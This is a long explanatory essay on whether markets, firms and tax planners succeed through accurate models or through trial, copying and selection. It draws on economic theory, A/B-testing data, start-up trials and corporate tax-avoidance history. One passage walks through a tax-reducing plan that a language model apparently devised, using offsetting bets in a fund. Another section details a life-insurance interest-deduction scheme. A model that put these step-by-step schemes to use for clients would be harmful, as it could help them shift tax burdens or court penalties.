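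Prices cycle in Scarf's example because households want goods in fixed pairs. Kenneth Arrow, Henry Block and Leonid Hurwicz proved in 1959 that the same price-adjustment rule always reaches equilibrium if goods are substitutes, so that a rise in the price of one increases demand for all the others. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* reports a double auction with real people, based on Scarf's example, in which average prices cycled or converged as the theory predicted. Kumar and Shubik (2004) add in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example* that the same equilibrium can be stable under one price-adjustment rule and unstable under another.

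In 1978, Donald Saari and Carl Simon proved that a rule for adjusting prices needs more than the shortages and surpluses if it has to reach equilibrium in every possible economy. It also needs nearly all the effects of each price on the demand for each good. With 1,000 goods, there are 1,000 shortages or surpluses but about a million such effects. These effects are a world model in the ordinary sense, because they can be used to predict what a change in prices will do. Planners who knew them in the bread economy could work out that they should lower the price of bread and leave the other two prices unchanged.

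Saari and Simon's result applies to rules that must never fail. If most goods in an economy are substitutes, planners or traders can manage with far less information, but they would be relying on the goods being substitutes, whether or not they knew it.

### Learning without knowing the other players

Traders also have to respond to each other. Suppose street sellers each choose a corner every morning, and each seller's earnings depend on where the others stand. They are in a Nash equilibrium if no seller could earn more by moving while the others stay put.

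In 2009 the economist Peyton Young described a rule by which people can find such an equilibrium even if they see only their own takings. A contented seller normally keeps to one corner, occasionally tries another, and stays there if it pays better. If takings at the usual corner stay low for two days running, the seller becomes discontented and tries corners at random, and is more likely to settle where takings are good. Young proved that if contented sellers experiment rarely enough, they will be in equilibrium nearly all the time. This holds for almost all games that have an equilibrium in which nobody needs to choose at random. The sellers don't need to know what the others want, or even that the others exist.

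However, Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proved in 2010 that when players begin knowing only their own payoffs, the number of rounds needed to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players, even if everyone can see everyone else's choices. Thirty sellers who each choose between two corners have over a billion possible arrangements, and in the worst case every method needs a search on roughly that scale. Players can much more quickly reach a looser kind of equilibrium in which they coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do at traffic lights.

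An equilibrium may also be bad for everyone in it. Young's rule would keep two shops open all night if each would lose customers by closing alone, even though both owners would prefer that both shops close.

### How betting rewards accuracy

The examples so far show how little traders need to know for a market to work. Markets also move money towards people who know more, which gives accurate models more influence over prices.

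Suppose an event happens with probability 0.6 in every round. Anna believes the probability is 0.6, and Ben believes it is 0.5. They start with £100 each and stake all their money in every round, in proportion to their beliefs. In the first round, Anna puts £60 on the event and £40 against it, while Ben puts £50 on each. They then divide the £200 in proportion to what each staked on the actual outcome. If the event happens, Anna ends up with about £109 and Ben with £91. If it doesn't, she has about £89 and he has £111.

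The ratio of Anna's wealth to Ben's therefore grows by a factor of 1.2 when the event happens and shrinks by a factor of 0.8 when it doesn't. This remains true in later rounds, however unequal they have become. Her average gain on him in log wealth per round is

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.02.

Over 500 rounds this adds up to about 10, so Anna will typically be more than 20,000 times as rich as Ben. In the short run, luck matters more than accuracy. Ben has nearly a 25% chance of being ahead after 50 rounds, but only about 1% after 500.

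The share of the money that is on the event acts as its price, and one can read it as the market's estimate of the probability. It begins at 0.55, halfway between the two beliefs. After 100 typical rounds it is about 0.59, and after 500 it is almost exactly 0.6. Neither Anna nor Ben has changed their mind, but the price improves because Anna has more of the money. It changes exactly as a Bayesian's estimate would if the Bayesian started out thinking Anna and Ben equally likely to be right.

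This kind of selection favours the most accurate bettor, but that doesn't always make the price accurate. If the two bettors had believed 0.5 and 0.7, the opening price would have been 0.6, exactly right. But believing 0.5 is slightly less costly than believing 0.7, so over tens of thousands of rounds the money would shift to the bettor who believes 0.5, and the price would move towards 0.5.

Real traders don't all bet in proportion to their beliefs, but those with more accurate beliefs still come out ahead under much more general conditions. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley in 2006, proved that among equally patient traders, those with persistently less accurate beliefs eventually lose almost all their wealth to those with more accurate ones, however cautious or bold they are. The proofs assume that markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on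 every possible outcome, and that the economy's total resources neither vanish nor grow without limit.

Patience can outweigh accuracy. Suppose Anna values consumption in the next round at 95% of consumption now, while Ben values it at 98%. He therefore saves more, which adds about 0.03 per round to his log wealth relative to hers. That is more than the 0.02 he loses through his worse beliefs, so in the long run he ends up with nearly all the wealth.

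Incomplete markets allow more exceptions. Blume and Easley gave examples in which traders with wrong beliefs drive out traders with correct ones. For instance, someone who is too optimistic about the only available investment may save more than a better-informed person and so grow richer. Actual markets are always incomplete, since nobody can buy a claim on every possible outcome, such as the level of their own wages in thirty years. The theorems therefore give a reason to expect some pressure towards accuracy, but they don't guarantee it.

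### What a market optimises

Gode and Sunder's auctions achieve close to the highest possible total gain from trade. This counts as optimisation by the definition used here, because very few possible pairings of buyers and sellers come so close to the maximum, and the auctions reliably find one. Total gain from trade differs from human welfare, though. If a rich person would pay £50 for a spare blanket and a freezing person has only £5, the total gain is higher if the rich person gets it. The total also leaves out people outside the trade, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory.

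Whether prices amount to a model depends on what someone uses them to predict. A manufacturer can usually predict the cost of another tonne of tin accurately from its price, but not what would happen to the price if they tried to buy half the world's supply. Like the slope in extremum seeking, the price describes only small changes from the present position. Nobody holds an accurate model of the whole market, but many miners, dealers and manufacturers hold accurate models of their own parts of it, and the price reflects a little of what each of them knows.

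The price of tin is enough to decide how much to use this month, but often not enough to decide whether to open a mine. Lange pointed out that present prices reflect present conditions, which large investments change. In his example, nobody wanted a television set until there was a television industry, so investors could not have used existing prices to predict how many sets they would sell.

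## Do firms succeed by understanding or by trying and copying?

Lange's television investors have no price to go by, so they must either predict demand or build a factory and see whether the sets sell. Economists have long disagreed about how strongly a firm's survival suggests that the people running it predicted well.

### Survivors without foresight

Economists usually assume that firms choose whatever earns them the most profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) objected that nobody can follow this rule when results are uncertain. Suppose one shop would earn between £40,000 and £60,000 a year, while another might lose £50,000 or earn £200,000. Telling the owner to maximise profit doesn't settle which one to open.

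A firm can survive by making some profit, even if it isn't the highest possible, and it does this by being better than its actual competitors, for whatever reason. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who each pick a road out of Chicago at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might credit their drivers with good planning. If the stations move to another road, the cars still moving will be the ones on that road, even though no driver has changed route.

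An industry can adapt even if none of its firms do. Suppose wages rise and every employer tells an interviewer that they won't change the size of their workforce. The firms that already use few workers per machine now have lower costs than the rest, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine.

Even a firm that survives for a very long time may owe its survival to luck. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss a coin once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses their lead. About 80 pairs would still be playing after ten years and about eight after a thousand (Alchian's figures are slightly higher). A company that has lasted a century may have been just as lucky. To judge whether it was, one would have to know how many companies started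 and what risks they took.

Alchian thought that real firms often copy successful ones rather than acting at random. Copying would explain customs such as standard mark-ups, and he thought that some firms innovate by accident because they copy badly. A firm can copy a practice without knowing why it works, but this can go wrong if the firm sees only the winners. Suppose 100 firms borrow heavily, and 90 go bankrupt while the other ten get very rich. A firm that copies the richest firms will borrow heavily too, and will probably go bankrupt.

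Alchian was more sceptical about trial and error inside a firm. It leads to the best option only if the firm can tell whether each trial succeeded, and only if a series of small improvements leads all the way there. He compares a firm that gets stuck at a smaller peak, as extremum seeking can, to a short-sighted grasshopper on top of one rock in a pile. He thought business rarely meets either condition. If the market has changed since last year, for example, a firm can't tell whether its new method or the change in the market caused this year's result. His argument therefore supports selection between firms more than the LessWrong objector's picture of staff who predict, try things and learn.

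### What selection needs

Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that economists can treat firms as if they maximised profit, because firms that don't come close to doing so tend to go out of business. He compared firms to expert billiards players, who play as if they had calculated every angle. According to *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008), economists had been arguing about this since 1939, when Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that businessmen set prices by a rule of thumb based on their full costs. Friedman answered that the rule of thumb doesn't matter if the surviving firms' prices are close to those that maximise profit.

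The online encyclopedia Econlib attributes much the same view to Alchian, but he made a weaker claim. If the other bakeries in a town waste a third of their flour, one that wastes a quarter will do well, even if it is far from the best possible bakery.

From 1964 onwards, the economist Sidney Winter examined the conditions under which selection would produce the result Friedman expected. Suppose half the bakeries in a country use a good method and half use a poor one, and that 5% of the good ones and 15% of the poor ones close each year. After 20 years, about 36% of the good bakeries and 4% of the poor ones remain, so nine in ten survivors use the good method. Selection works well in this example only because several conditions hold.

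First, the bakeries have to keep their habits. If each tossed a coin every January to choose its method, half the survivors would use the poor method the following year, however many bakeries had closed. Second, at least one bakery must have tried the good method, since selection can't favour a method that nobody uses.

Selection also needs enough time. If only 1% of bakeries use the good method at first, and new bakeries copy existing ones at random, the method takes about 41 years to reach half of them. If customers' tastes change every 20 years, a different method may be best long before then.

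Finally, the better firms have to expand. In the betting example, Anna's stakes grew automatically as she won, but a profitable bakery grows only if its owner wants to expand and can pay for it. If the good bakeries stay small and the poor ones earn just enough to stay open, most people may go on eating badly made bread.

### A slow test outside and fast plans inside

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern also objects that firms can't reproduce, even though they vary and bankruptcy selects among them. A bacterium's offspring are nearly identical to it, whereas a company's new division may lack whatever made the company successful. This may be why large differences in efficiency between firms persist, and why the best firms don't take over one industry after another.

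Owners also learn very little from bankruptcy. Gwern imagines running a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions of decisions and gets at most one bit of information about all of them together. If the firm fails, the owner can't tell whether the cause was the accountant, the location or a war on another continent. Someone would have to compare a great many firms to find out which decisions tend to go with survival.

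So managers rely on faster signals, such as daily users, and on forecasts and planning software. These are much more informative, but they can be wrong. For example, an app can gain users every day by paying people to join, and its managers may mistake this for success until the money runs out. In Gwern's account, bankruptcy is a slow test that limits how long a firm can follow a misleading signal, while most good decisions come from fast planning inside the firm.

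DeepMind used a similar arrangement in 2018 to train programs to play a team game of capture the flag. Within each game, the programs learned from points, which they earned often. But a program could collect many points and still lose, so DeepMind also selected among 30 programs for winning. It replaced the weaker programs with altered copies of the better ones. The alterations included changes to the weight each program gave to different kinds of points, so selection corrected the signals that the programs learned from.

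Gwern also gives the example of PILCO, a program that learns a model and plans with it. PILCO can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in as few as 10 attempts, while standard methods without a model can struggle to do it in 10,000. But PILCO needs so much computation that it can't handle much harder problems.

The outer test checks only whether a firm can pay its bills, and a firm may manage this because it has a monopoly or because the government rescues it. Gwern is therefore too generous in describing the test as unbiased.

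The nested account still explains why models and trial and error are complements. Suppose a company can test 100 ideas a year, and one idea in ten would raise its profit. If it picks ideas at random and the tests are perfect, it finds ten good ones. If its managers predict well enough that one in five of the ideas they pick is good, the same 100 tests find 20. Without tests, these managers would launch 80 useless or harmful ideas along with the 20 good ones. A better model makes each test more likely to find a good idea, and testing lets the company profit from a model that would otherwise be too inaccurate to act on.

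### How often do companies' ideas work?

Large technology companies do something close to this. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to see either the current version of a web page or a changed one. Both groups use the site at the same time, so changes in the market affect them equally, which largely removes Alchian's problem of comparing this year with last year. According to ExP Platform, the website of a former Microsoft testing project, Microsoft, Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook and Google were each running more than 10,000 such tests a year by 2017.

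Most of the ideas fail. The table gives figures collected in *Designing A/B Testing Experiments for Long-Term Growth*, published by GrowthBook, which sells testing software.

| Company or product | Success rate | Share of apparent successes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22% |

The last column follows from the one before it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas really work and the other 900 make no difference. A typical test detects 80 of the 100 good ideas. It also wrongly reports an improvement for 2.5% of the useless ones, or about 22. So about 22 of the 102 apparent successes are false. Better predictions therefore also make a company's test results more trustworthy, because a larger share of the ideas it tests will work.

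Companies define "success" differently. At Microsoft, it meant a statistically significant improvement (Dmitriev, 2016). A third of ideas achieved this, a third made no significant difference, and a third made things significantly worse. The 10% figure for Google seems to count tests that led to a business change. Companies can also launch an idea after an unsuccessful first test. ExP Platform describes a study of 21,220 experiments at Bing, where the code from 33.4% eventually reached all users, about twice the success rate in the table. This took 42 days on average and often involved several rounds of testing, so teams had time to fix problems.

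These rates show that experts are poor at predicting which of their own ideas will work, but not that they know nothing. Random changes would probably do far worse, though nobody tests them for comparison. The rates also depend on how good the product already is. Bing (2013) reported that fewer than a third of ideas improved what they were meant to improve, and that the share was lower for products that engineers had already optimised, such as its own search engine.

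The few successes can be worth a great deal. ExP Platform reports that Bing made dozens of small improvements a month, which together raised revenue per search by 10–25% a year. One change raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, although its value was underappreciated until the test.

A company still needs some understanding to decide what to measure. In 2012, Ron Kohavi, who had led Microsoft's testing project, and several colleagues described a bug that made Bing's search results worse. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more adverts. A company that kept whatever raised these numbers would have kept the bug. The engineers knew that people who get bad results eventually switch to another search engine, but a short test couldn't show this.

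Companies can also run fewer trials by copying, though somebody still has to test each feature first. Kohavi notes in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* that about 10–20% of Bing's own ideas succeeded, but features that competitors had already tested and launched succeeded more often.

### Do start-ups that test grow faster?

In *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019) followed 35,918 technology start-ups for 173 weeks. They used one database that records which software each website runs and another that estimates its weekly page views. About 17% of the start-ups used an A/B testing tool at some point.

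Start-ups with a testing tool had about 16 times as many page views as those without, but most of this gap reflected other differences between them. When Koning and colleagues compared each start-up with itself before and after it adopted a tool, the difference shrank to about 59%. It shrank to about 13% when they also accounted for how many other web technologies the start-up used, and to 9% when they allowed each start-up its own growth trend. (These figures convert the paper's logarithmic estimates into percentages. Koning and colleagues read the estimates directly as 280%, 46%, 11.8% and 8.5%.)

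*Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2022), the published version, reports an improvement of 30–100% after a year of use. The earlier version estimated about 8%, so the result seems to depend heavily on how one analyses the data.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from testing, because the start-ups chose whether to adopt a tool. A start-up might buy one in the same month that it hires a marketing team, and grow because of the marketing. Two checks in the 2019 version are somewhat reassuring. Page views showed no upward trend in the year before adoption, and adopting a library of fonts, which should have little effect on page views, had no positive effect once Koning and colleagues applied the same controls. But they couldn't see which tests the start-ups ran, and more page views don't necessarily mean more profit.

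Testing was also associated with more extreme results. After adopting a tool, start-ups were slightly more likely to have weeks with over 100,000 page views, but also weeks with none. The youngest were especially likely to lose all their visitors, which Koning and colleagues interpret as a sign that these start-ups found out sooner that an idea doesn't work. There was modest evidence that start-ups gained more from testing if their founders had worked at other start-ups before. If so, this is probably because experienced founders have better ideas to test.

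### Teaching entrepreneurs to form theories

Randomised trials avoid the problem of firms choosing their own approach. Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues randomly assigned 116 Italian start-ups to one of two courses in 2016 and published the results in 2020. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined this trial with three later ones in Milan, Turin and London, covering 759 firms in total.

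Both groups had the same number of sessions with the same instructors, and both learned to describe their business model and to gather evidence through interviews, surveys and A/B tests. But only the treated group learned to write down a theory of why their business would create value, derive predictions from it, and design tests of those predictions. The control group could use the same techniques however they liked.

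One participant in London, who sold consumer electronics, had a theory that customers don't care about technical details and just want to solve a particular problem. To test it, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices and others only as products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business. A seller who tried different adverts without a theory might have found the same one, but the theory also suggests how to advertise cables and batteries.

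Research assistants then telephoned the firms about once a month, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. About a third of the firms dropped their project during this period. The training raised the chance of dropping a project by about 10 percentage points, and treated firms that stopped tended to do so earlier. Camuffo and colleagues consider this a benefit because it saves people from wasting time on bad ideas. That is plausible, but nobody can know what the abandoned projects would have earned.

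The results on changing course are less consistent. The 2020 paper reported that trained entrepreneurs made more major changes to their product or target customers. An early draft of the larger study, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported that they made fewer. The final version found no clear difference in the average number of changes, but trained entrepreneurs were 8 percentage points more likely to change course exactly once and 4 points less likely to do so more than twice. This fits the idea that a theory helps people focus their search, but the researchers found this pattern only after two simpler ones had not held up.

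Treated firms earned about €7,000 more on average than control firms. Average revenue across the whole sample was about €15,800. The difference was positive in all four trials but statistically significant in only one. A few firms earned most of the revenue. The largest earned €1.49 million, which alone adds about €3,900 to its group's average. The combined result is encouraging, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

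### Better models or better tests?

These trials come closer than the other evidence to separating the effect of understanding from that of trial and error, since both groups learned how to run tests. The treated group did better, which suggests that trial and error works better when a theory guides it. But the treated entrepreneurs also got feedback on whether their tests suited their predictions, so they may have done better only because they ran better tests. To find out, researchers would need a third group that learned to run rigorous tests without forming a theory.

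Camuffo and colleagues also did not measure whether the entrepreneurs' theories were accurate. They suggest that theories helped in two ways. A theory lets an entrepreneur rank ideas before trying any, and so start with the most promising. It also makes the entrepreneur aware that the theory could be wrong, and therefore more demanding about evidence. Camuffo and colleagues think this second effect explains why more of the treated firms stopped. Demanding more evidence resembles the remedy for the optimiser's curse, in which a planner lowers the most optimistic estimates before acting on them. An inaccurate theory could help in this way too, if writing it down makes someone notice what could go wrong.

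A trial in Kenya tested business advice without this kind of training. In 2023 Nicholas Otis and colleagues reported that they had given some of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser based on GPT-4, a language model much weaker than today's, and the rest a standard business guide. Over five months, the adviser had no effect on average performance. Owners who had been doing well did about 20% better with it, while those who had been struggling did about 10% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. The adviser may have had more general business knowledge than most of the owners, but its only information about each business came from the owner.

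## How do companies learn to pay less tax?

A tax adviser, unlike the AI adviser in Kenya, can look up much of what determines a client's results. Statutes, regulations and court rulings describe which actions lead to which taxes, so an adviser can compare plans on paper before a company carries one out. This makes tax a surprising example for the LessWrong objector to choose, who thought companies always manage to minimise their taxes over time by predicting, trying things and learning.

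The objector wrote of a corporation "evading" tax law, but probably meant avoiding tax, which is arranging its affairs within the law so that it owes less. Evasion means breaking the law, for example by hiding income. The boundary is often unclear in advance, because many plans rest on a disputed reading of the law, and a company may learn only years later whether a court accepts that reading.

### Do companies always minimise their taxes?

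Dyreng, Hanlon and Maydew (2007), in *Long-Run Corporate Tax Avoidance*, measured how long companies can keep their taxes low. They divided the income tax each company actually paid over ten years by its profit before tax over the same years. A company that earned $1 billion and paid $250 million would have a rate of 25%.

They used ten years because a single year can mislead. A company that lost money last year, for example, may owe nothing on this year's profit. This is probably one reason why between 18% and 24% of profitable large corporations owed no federal income tax in 2008–2012, according to GAO, the US government's audit office.

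The official US tax rate was 35%, and the 2,077 companies in the ten-year study paid about 30% on average. About a quarter kept their rate below 20%. Low annual rates lasted longer than high ones, so some companies had apparently found methods they could repeat.

In *Tax Avoidance and Multinational Firm Behavior* (2019), Dyreng and Hanlon made the same calculation with data from 1988 to 2017. About 17% of ten-year rates were below 20%, but 15% were above 50%. Over the full thirty years, 567 companies had an average rate of 35%, and only 49 of them were below 20%. So the objector is wrong to say "always". In 2002 the legal scholar David Weisbach called the question of why companies don't avoid more tax the "undersheltering puzzle".

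A company with a high rate may still have learned something, though. The measure misses methods that lower taxes and reported profit together, such as paying interest on debt. Companies also want the most profit after tax, which can mean paying more tax. At a 21% tax rate, for example, a taxable bond that pays 6% leaves 4.7% after tax, which is more than a tax-free bond that pays 4%.

There is better evidence that companies pay less tax over time. Dyreng, Hanlon and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in corporate effective tax rates over the past 25 years*, found that companies' effective tax rates fell substantially between 1988 and 2012. The fall was about 0.4 percentage points a year, or ten points in all, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *The curious case of declining tax rates*. The official rate barely changed over the same period. Rates fell about as fast for purely domestic companies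 as for multinationals, which can move profits abroad. Gradual learning would fit this pattern, but so would new tax breaks, and the factors the researchers measured explained little of the fall.

In 2018 the average one-year rate was lower still, at 24% for multinationals and 16% for domestic companies. That drop is easier to explain, because Congress had just cut the official rate from 35% to 21%.

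### A plan that followed the text and failed

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering* explains that she would have owed tax on a dividend if United had sold the shares and passed the proceeds on to her. But tax law let companies transfer assets tax-free in a reorganisation. On 18 September United set up a new company, Averill. Three days later it transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all of its own shares to Gregory. Within days Averill closed down and gave her the Monitor shares, which she sold immediately.

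Gregory had met the technical requirements of the statute, and the Board of Tax Appeals ruled in her favour. The appeals court ruled against her, although it accepted that nobody has a "patriotic duty to increase one's taxes", a remark that judges still quote, as vLex's *Gregory v. Helvering* records. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Averill had done no business and nobody had ever intended it to do any, so the transaction wasn't the kind of reorganisation that the statute covered.

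Gregory's plan worked only in her advisers' model of the law. They had read the words of the statute correctly, but they also needed to predict how judges would apply them. The final ruling took more than six years, and it was useful to other planners too because courts apply such rulings to later cases. Advisers have since had to ask whether a plan has any purpose apart from saving tax.

Most tax plans never reach a court, and the lack of a challenge is weak evidence that a plan is legal. Suppose officials examine one company in ten each year and would reject a certain scheme whenever they saw it. A company that uses the scheme for five years has a 59% chance of never being examined, and its managers could easily conclude that the scheme is legal.

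Companies may not care whether a tax scheme is legally correct. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, explain that many US schemes are "viable" without being correct. The argument for such a scheme is good enough that the company may escape penalties, but the scheme would fail in court, so the company hopes that nobody checks. A planner who wants to predict what a company will pay therefore needs a model of the auditors as well as the law.

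### Redesigning a scheme around a new rule

*The Spread of Aggressive Corporate Tax Reporting* (Brown, 2008) describes how one scheme developed over several decades. In the United States, some life insurance policies build up savings, and the owner pays no tax on the interest as it accumulates. A company could insure an employee, pay large premiums, borrow the money back from the insurer and deduct the interest on the loan from its taxable profit.

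If the company borrows $1,000 at 8% and the policy earns 7%, it loses $10 a year before tax. At a tax rate of 35%, deducting the $80 of interest saves it $28, so it gains $18 after tax.

In 1986 Congress limited the deduction to the interest on $50,000 of loans per insured person. Companies had mostly insured executives, so the limit should have kept the scheme small. Promoters responded by getting companies to insure ordinary employees as well. Winn-Dixie, a supermarket chain, covered nearly all of its 36,000 employees, which would have allowed up to $1.8 billion of loans with deductible interest, compared with $2.5 million for fifty executives. The promoters used computer programs to find the largest deduction that kept every policy within the legal limits. Early estimates were that Winn-Dixie's plan would cost $700 million before tax and save $2.7 billion after tax over sixty years.

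Congress reacted in 1996 by restricting the deduction to 20 people per company. From 1999 the courts ruled against three companies, including Winn-Dixie, because their schemes lacked economic substance. But similar policies have been popular with banks since 1996, and sellers present them as a way to fund employee benefits.

The promoters seem to have found their new design mostly by reading the rules. The 1986 limit applied per person, so anyone could work out on paper that insuring more people would avoid it. Blind trial and error would have been far too slow. The 36 past schemes that Blair-Stanek and colleagues collected average about four steps, and choosing each step from just 100 legal actions would give 100 million possible four-step plans. Between 1986 and 2003, Congress and the courts gave the insurance promoters only about five clear verdicts to learn from.

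At least one buyer foresaw that the law might change and planned for it. Court documents show that the finance chief of Camelot, a music retailer, wanted a contract that would let the company cancel its purchase if Congress restricted the scheme in 1990.

### Copying through shared directors

Promoters sold the insurance scheme ready-made, so companies didn't have to design it. A buyer needed to understand it only well enough to decide whether to trust the seller.

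Brown also tested whether companies copied each other. In the 2008 version of her study, a company was no more likely to adopt the scheme if others in its industry had done so, or if it shared an auditor with an earlier user. The published version, *The Spread of Aggressive Corporate Tax Reporting* (Brown, 2011), found the same for industries and auditors. It also covered boards, and found that companies were more likely to adopt the scheme if they shared a director with an earlier user. It found weak evidence that the scheme spread between companies in the same area.

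Brown and Drake (2014), in *Network ties among low-tax firms*, found a similar pattern for tax rates in general. Companies with more board ties to low-tax companies paid lower rates themselves. The link was stronger if the two companies had similar operations and strategies, if the shared director was an executive, or if both used the same local auditor. We would expect this if directors pass on methods, since a method is more likely to suit a similar company. But companies that want low taxes may also choose directors with low-tax experience, in which case the association would overstate the effect of copying.

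Managers may also take methods for reducing tax from one company to another. UNC Kenan-Flagler describes a study of 908 top executives who worked at more than one company between 1992 and 2006. Some had a substantial effect on the tax their companies paid, but the researchers couldn't predict which ones from their age, education or time in the job.

A company that copies a scheme can also lose it because of a court ruling against another company. By 2000 the US tax authority had identified 85 cases of the insurance scheme and was investigating 50 more. Its court victories against three companies effectively ended the scheme for every company using it. In 2001 the authority offered to settle with companies that gave up 80% of their interest deductions.

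### When governments respond

Tax law may change because companies have found a loophole, unlike an engine's design, which stays the same after an engineer finds its best setting. In 2015 and 2016, Erik Hemberg, Una-May O'Reilly and colleagues simulated a contest of this kind, in which tax evaders and the policies for choosing whom to audit adapted to each other. A scheme that escapes current audits spreads, which gives auditors a reason to look for it. Evaders then gain by changing the scheme, so none stays the best for long. Blair-Stanek and colleagues note that it is unclear how far such simulations can grow, because translating even a few sections of tax law into code takes a lot of work.

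The largest recent response by governments is the global minimum tax. A multinational group with annual revenue of at least €750 million now owes a top-up tax if it pays less than 15% on its profits in a country. Moving €100 million of profit from a country that taxes it at 25% to one that taxes it at 5% used to save such a group €20 million a year. With the top-up it saves €10 million, or slightly more if the group has staff and equipment in the low-tax country, because these reduce the profit that the top-up applies to.

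More than 60 jurisdictions have introduced the tax. The OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that coordinates it, estimates that it raised an extra €79–109 billion in 2024, according to *全球最低税首年增收超千亿美元 未影响就业与投资* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 中财网. The OECD also compared companies just above and just below the revenue threshold, and found that the tax raised the tax rates of the companies it covered. Many large companies therefore paid more tax than before, despite decades of experience in reducing it.

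The effect of the top-up tax varies a great deal between countries. The Irish government expects it to raise €5 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Hungary taxed company profits at only 9%, but just 128 of 3,349 returns for 2024 showed any top-up to pay, according to Portfolio's *Százmilliárdos extra bevételt remél a Tisza-kormány* (2026). The headline rate alone is a poor guide to who owes the top-up, because other Hungarian taxes, such as the local business tax, also count towards the 15%.

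The rules also keep changing. The country with the low tax can collect the top-up. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. The United States objected to other countries taxing its companies this way. Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* (2026) explains that in January 2026 the countries behind the tax agreed to exempt US-headed groups from all top-ups except those a country charges on profits earned within its own borders. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* (2026) raises the possibility that some foreign groups will now move their parent company to the United States.

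Governments look for loopholes too. A country could try to keep the top-up money with a tax that applies only to groups that would otherwise owe it elsewhere. Under guidance issued in September 2026, such taxes generally won't count towards the 15%, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026). An adviser can work out the consequences of a new rule from its text on the day it appears, while a company that relied on its own past results would have to wait for its next tax bill to learn them.

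### Searching tax law by computer

If the law is a written model, a computer should be able to search it. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles turned a small selection of tax and company law into a program. An imaginary American company owned a patent and wanted to earn money from it in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland. It could set up subsidiaries, license the patent to them or transfer it. Sales were the same under every complete plan, so any difference in profit between these plans came from their legal structure.

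The search found groups of plans that were clearly more profitable than the rest. The most profitable group relied on two Dutch rules about dealings with low-tax places such as Bermuda. These rules were part of the "Dutch sandwich", an arrangement that companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020. But Fratrič and colleagues chose the laws to illustrate this known scheme, so it is unclear whether their method would find an unknown one in the full tax code.

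Language models can work directly from the legal text. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) describes a proposed tool, Shelter Check, that would let officials find schemes before tax advisers do. To test how close models were to finding schemes, Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave two models the relevant laws, starting facts and goals for each of their 36 past schemes. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a workable plan in 11 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in seven.

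One of o1-preview's plans appears to be new. It uses an investment fund that makes two bets that exactly offset each other. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, and one bet gains $100 while the other loses $100. The fund closes the losing bet, which gives the taxpayer a tax loss of $90. Other investors then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet, and the taxpayer reports a gain of $10. The taxpayer can deduct a net loss of $80, although the two bets together lost nothing.

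An expert judged that this plan works legally, but that judgement is a prediction, and Gregory's plan also satisfied the text. The models were much worse than the expert at judging plans. Blair-Stanek and colleagues put a fatal flaw into each of the 36 schemes, and three newer models still rated between 12 and 20 of them viable. A search that used one of these models to score schemes would tend to pick those the model overrates.

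Other tests found more basic mistakes. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), leading models often used the wrong tax tables when they calculated personal tax returns. All the models in *TaxPraBen* (2026), a test of Chinese tax practice, struggled with reasoning tasks. *SteuerLLM* (2026) reports that a fairly small model trained on German tax law beat some much larger general models on university exam questions, which suggests that detailed knowledge of the rules matters a lot. Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and today's models are far more capable.

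### Modelling, trial and imitation

The way companies invent tax schemes supports azsantosk's view more than the objector's. A scheme with several steps has to fit the wording of the law closely, and planners get too few verdicts to find one by trial and error. Their model only has to be accurate about the few rules the scheme uses and at least roughly right about how auditors and judges will react. Planners learn about those reactions mostly from real cases, including other people's.

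The objector has a stronger case about how schemes spread, since a company can buy or copy one without being able to design it. Trial and error may also achieve more in simpler matters, such as finding how high a value an inspector will accept for a painting or a patent, because a company can claim a little more each year until someone objects. Blair-Stanek and colleagues left schemes based on uncertain values out of their collection, so it probably makes tax avoidance look more like a search through legal texts than it is.

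## Does science succeed because its theories are accurate?

Unlike a tax adviser, who can read the rules before making a plan, scientists have to work out nature's rules from what happens when they try things. The LessWrong objector therefore gave science as a second example of learning through contact with the world. But azsantosk's side can also cite science, because scientists can predict eclipses centuries in advance.

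### Are scientific guesses blind?
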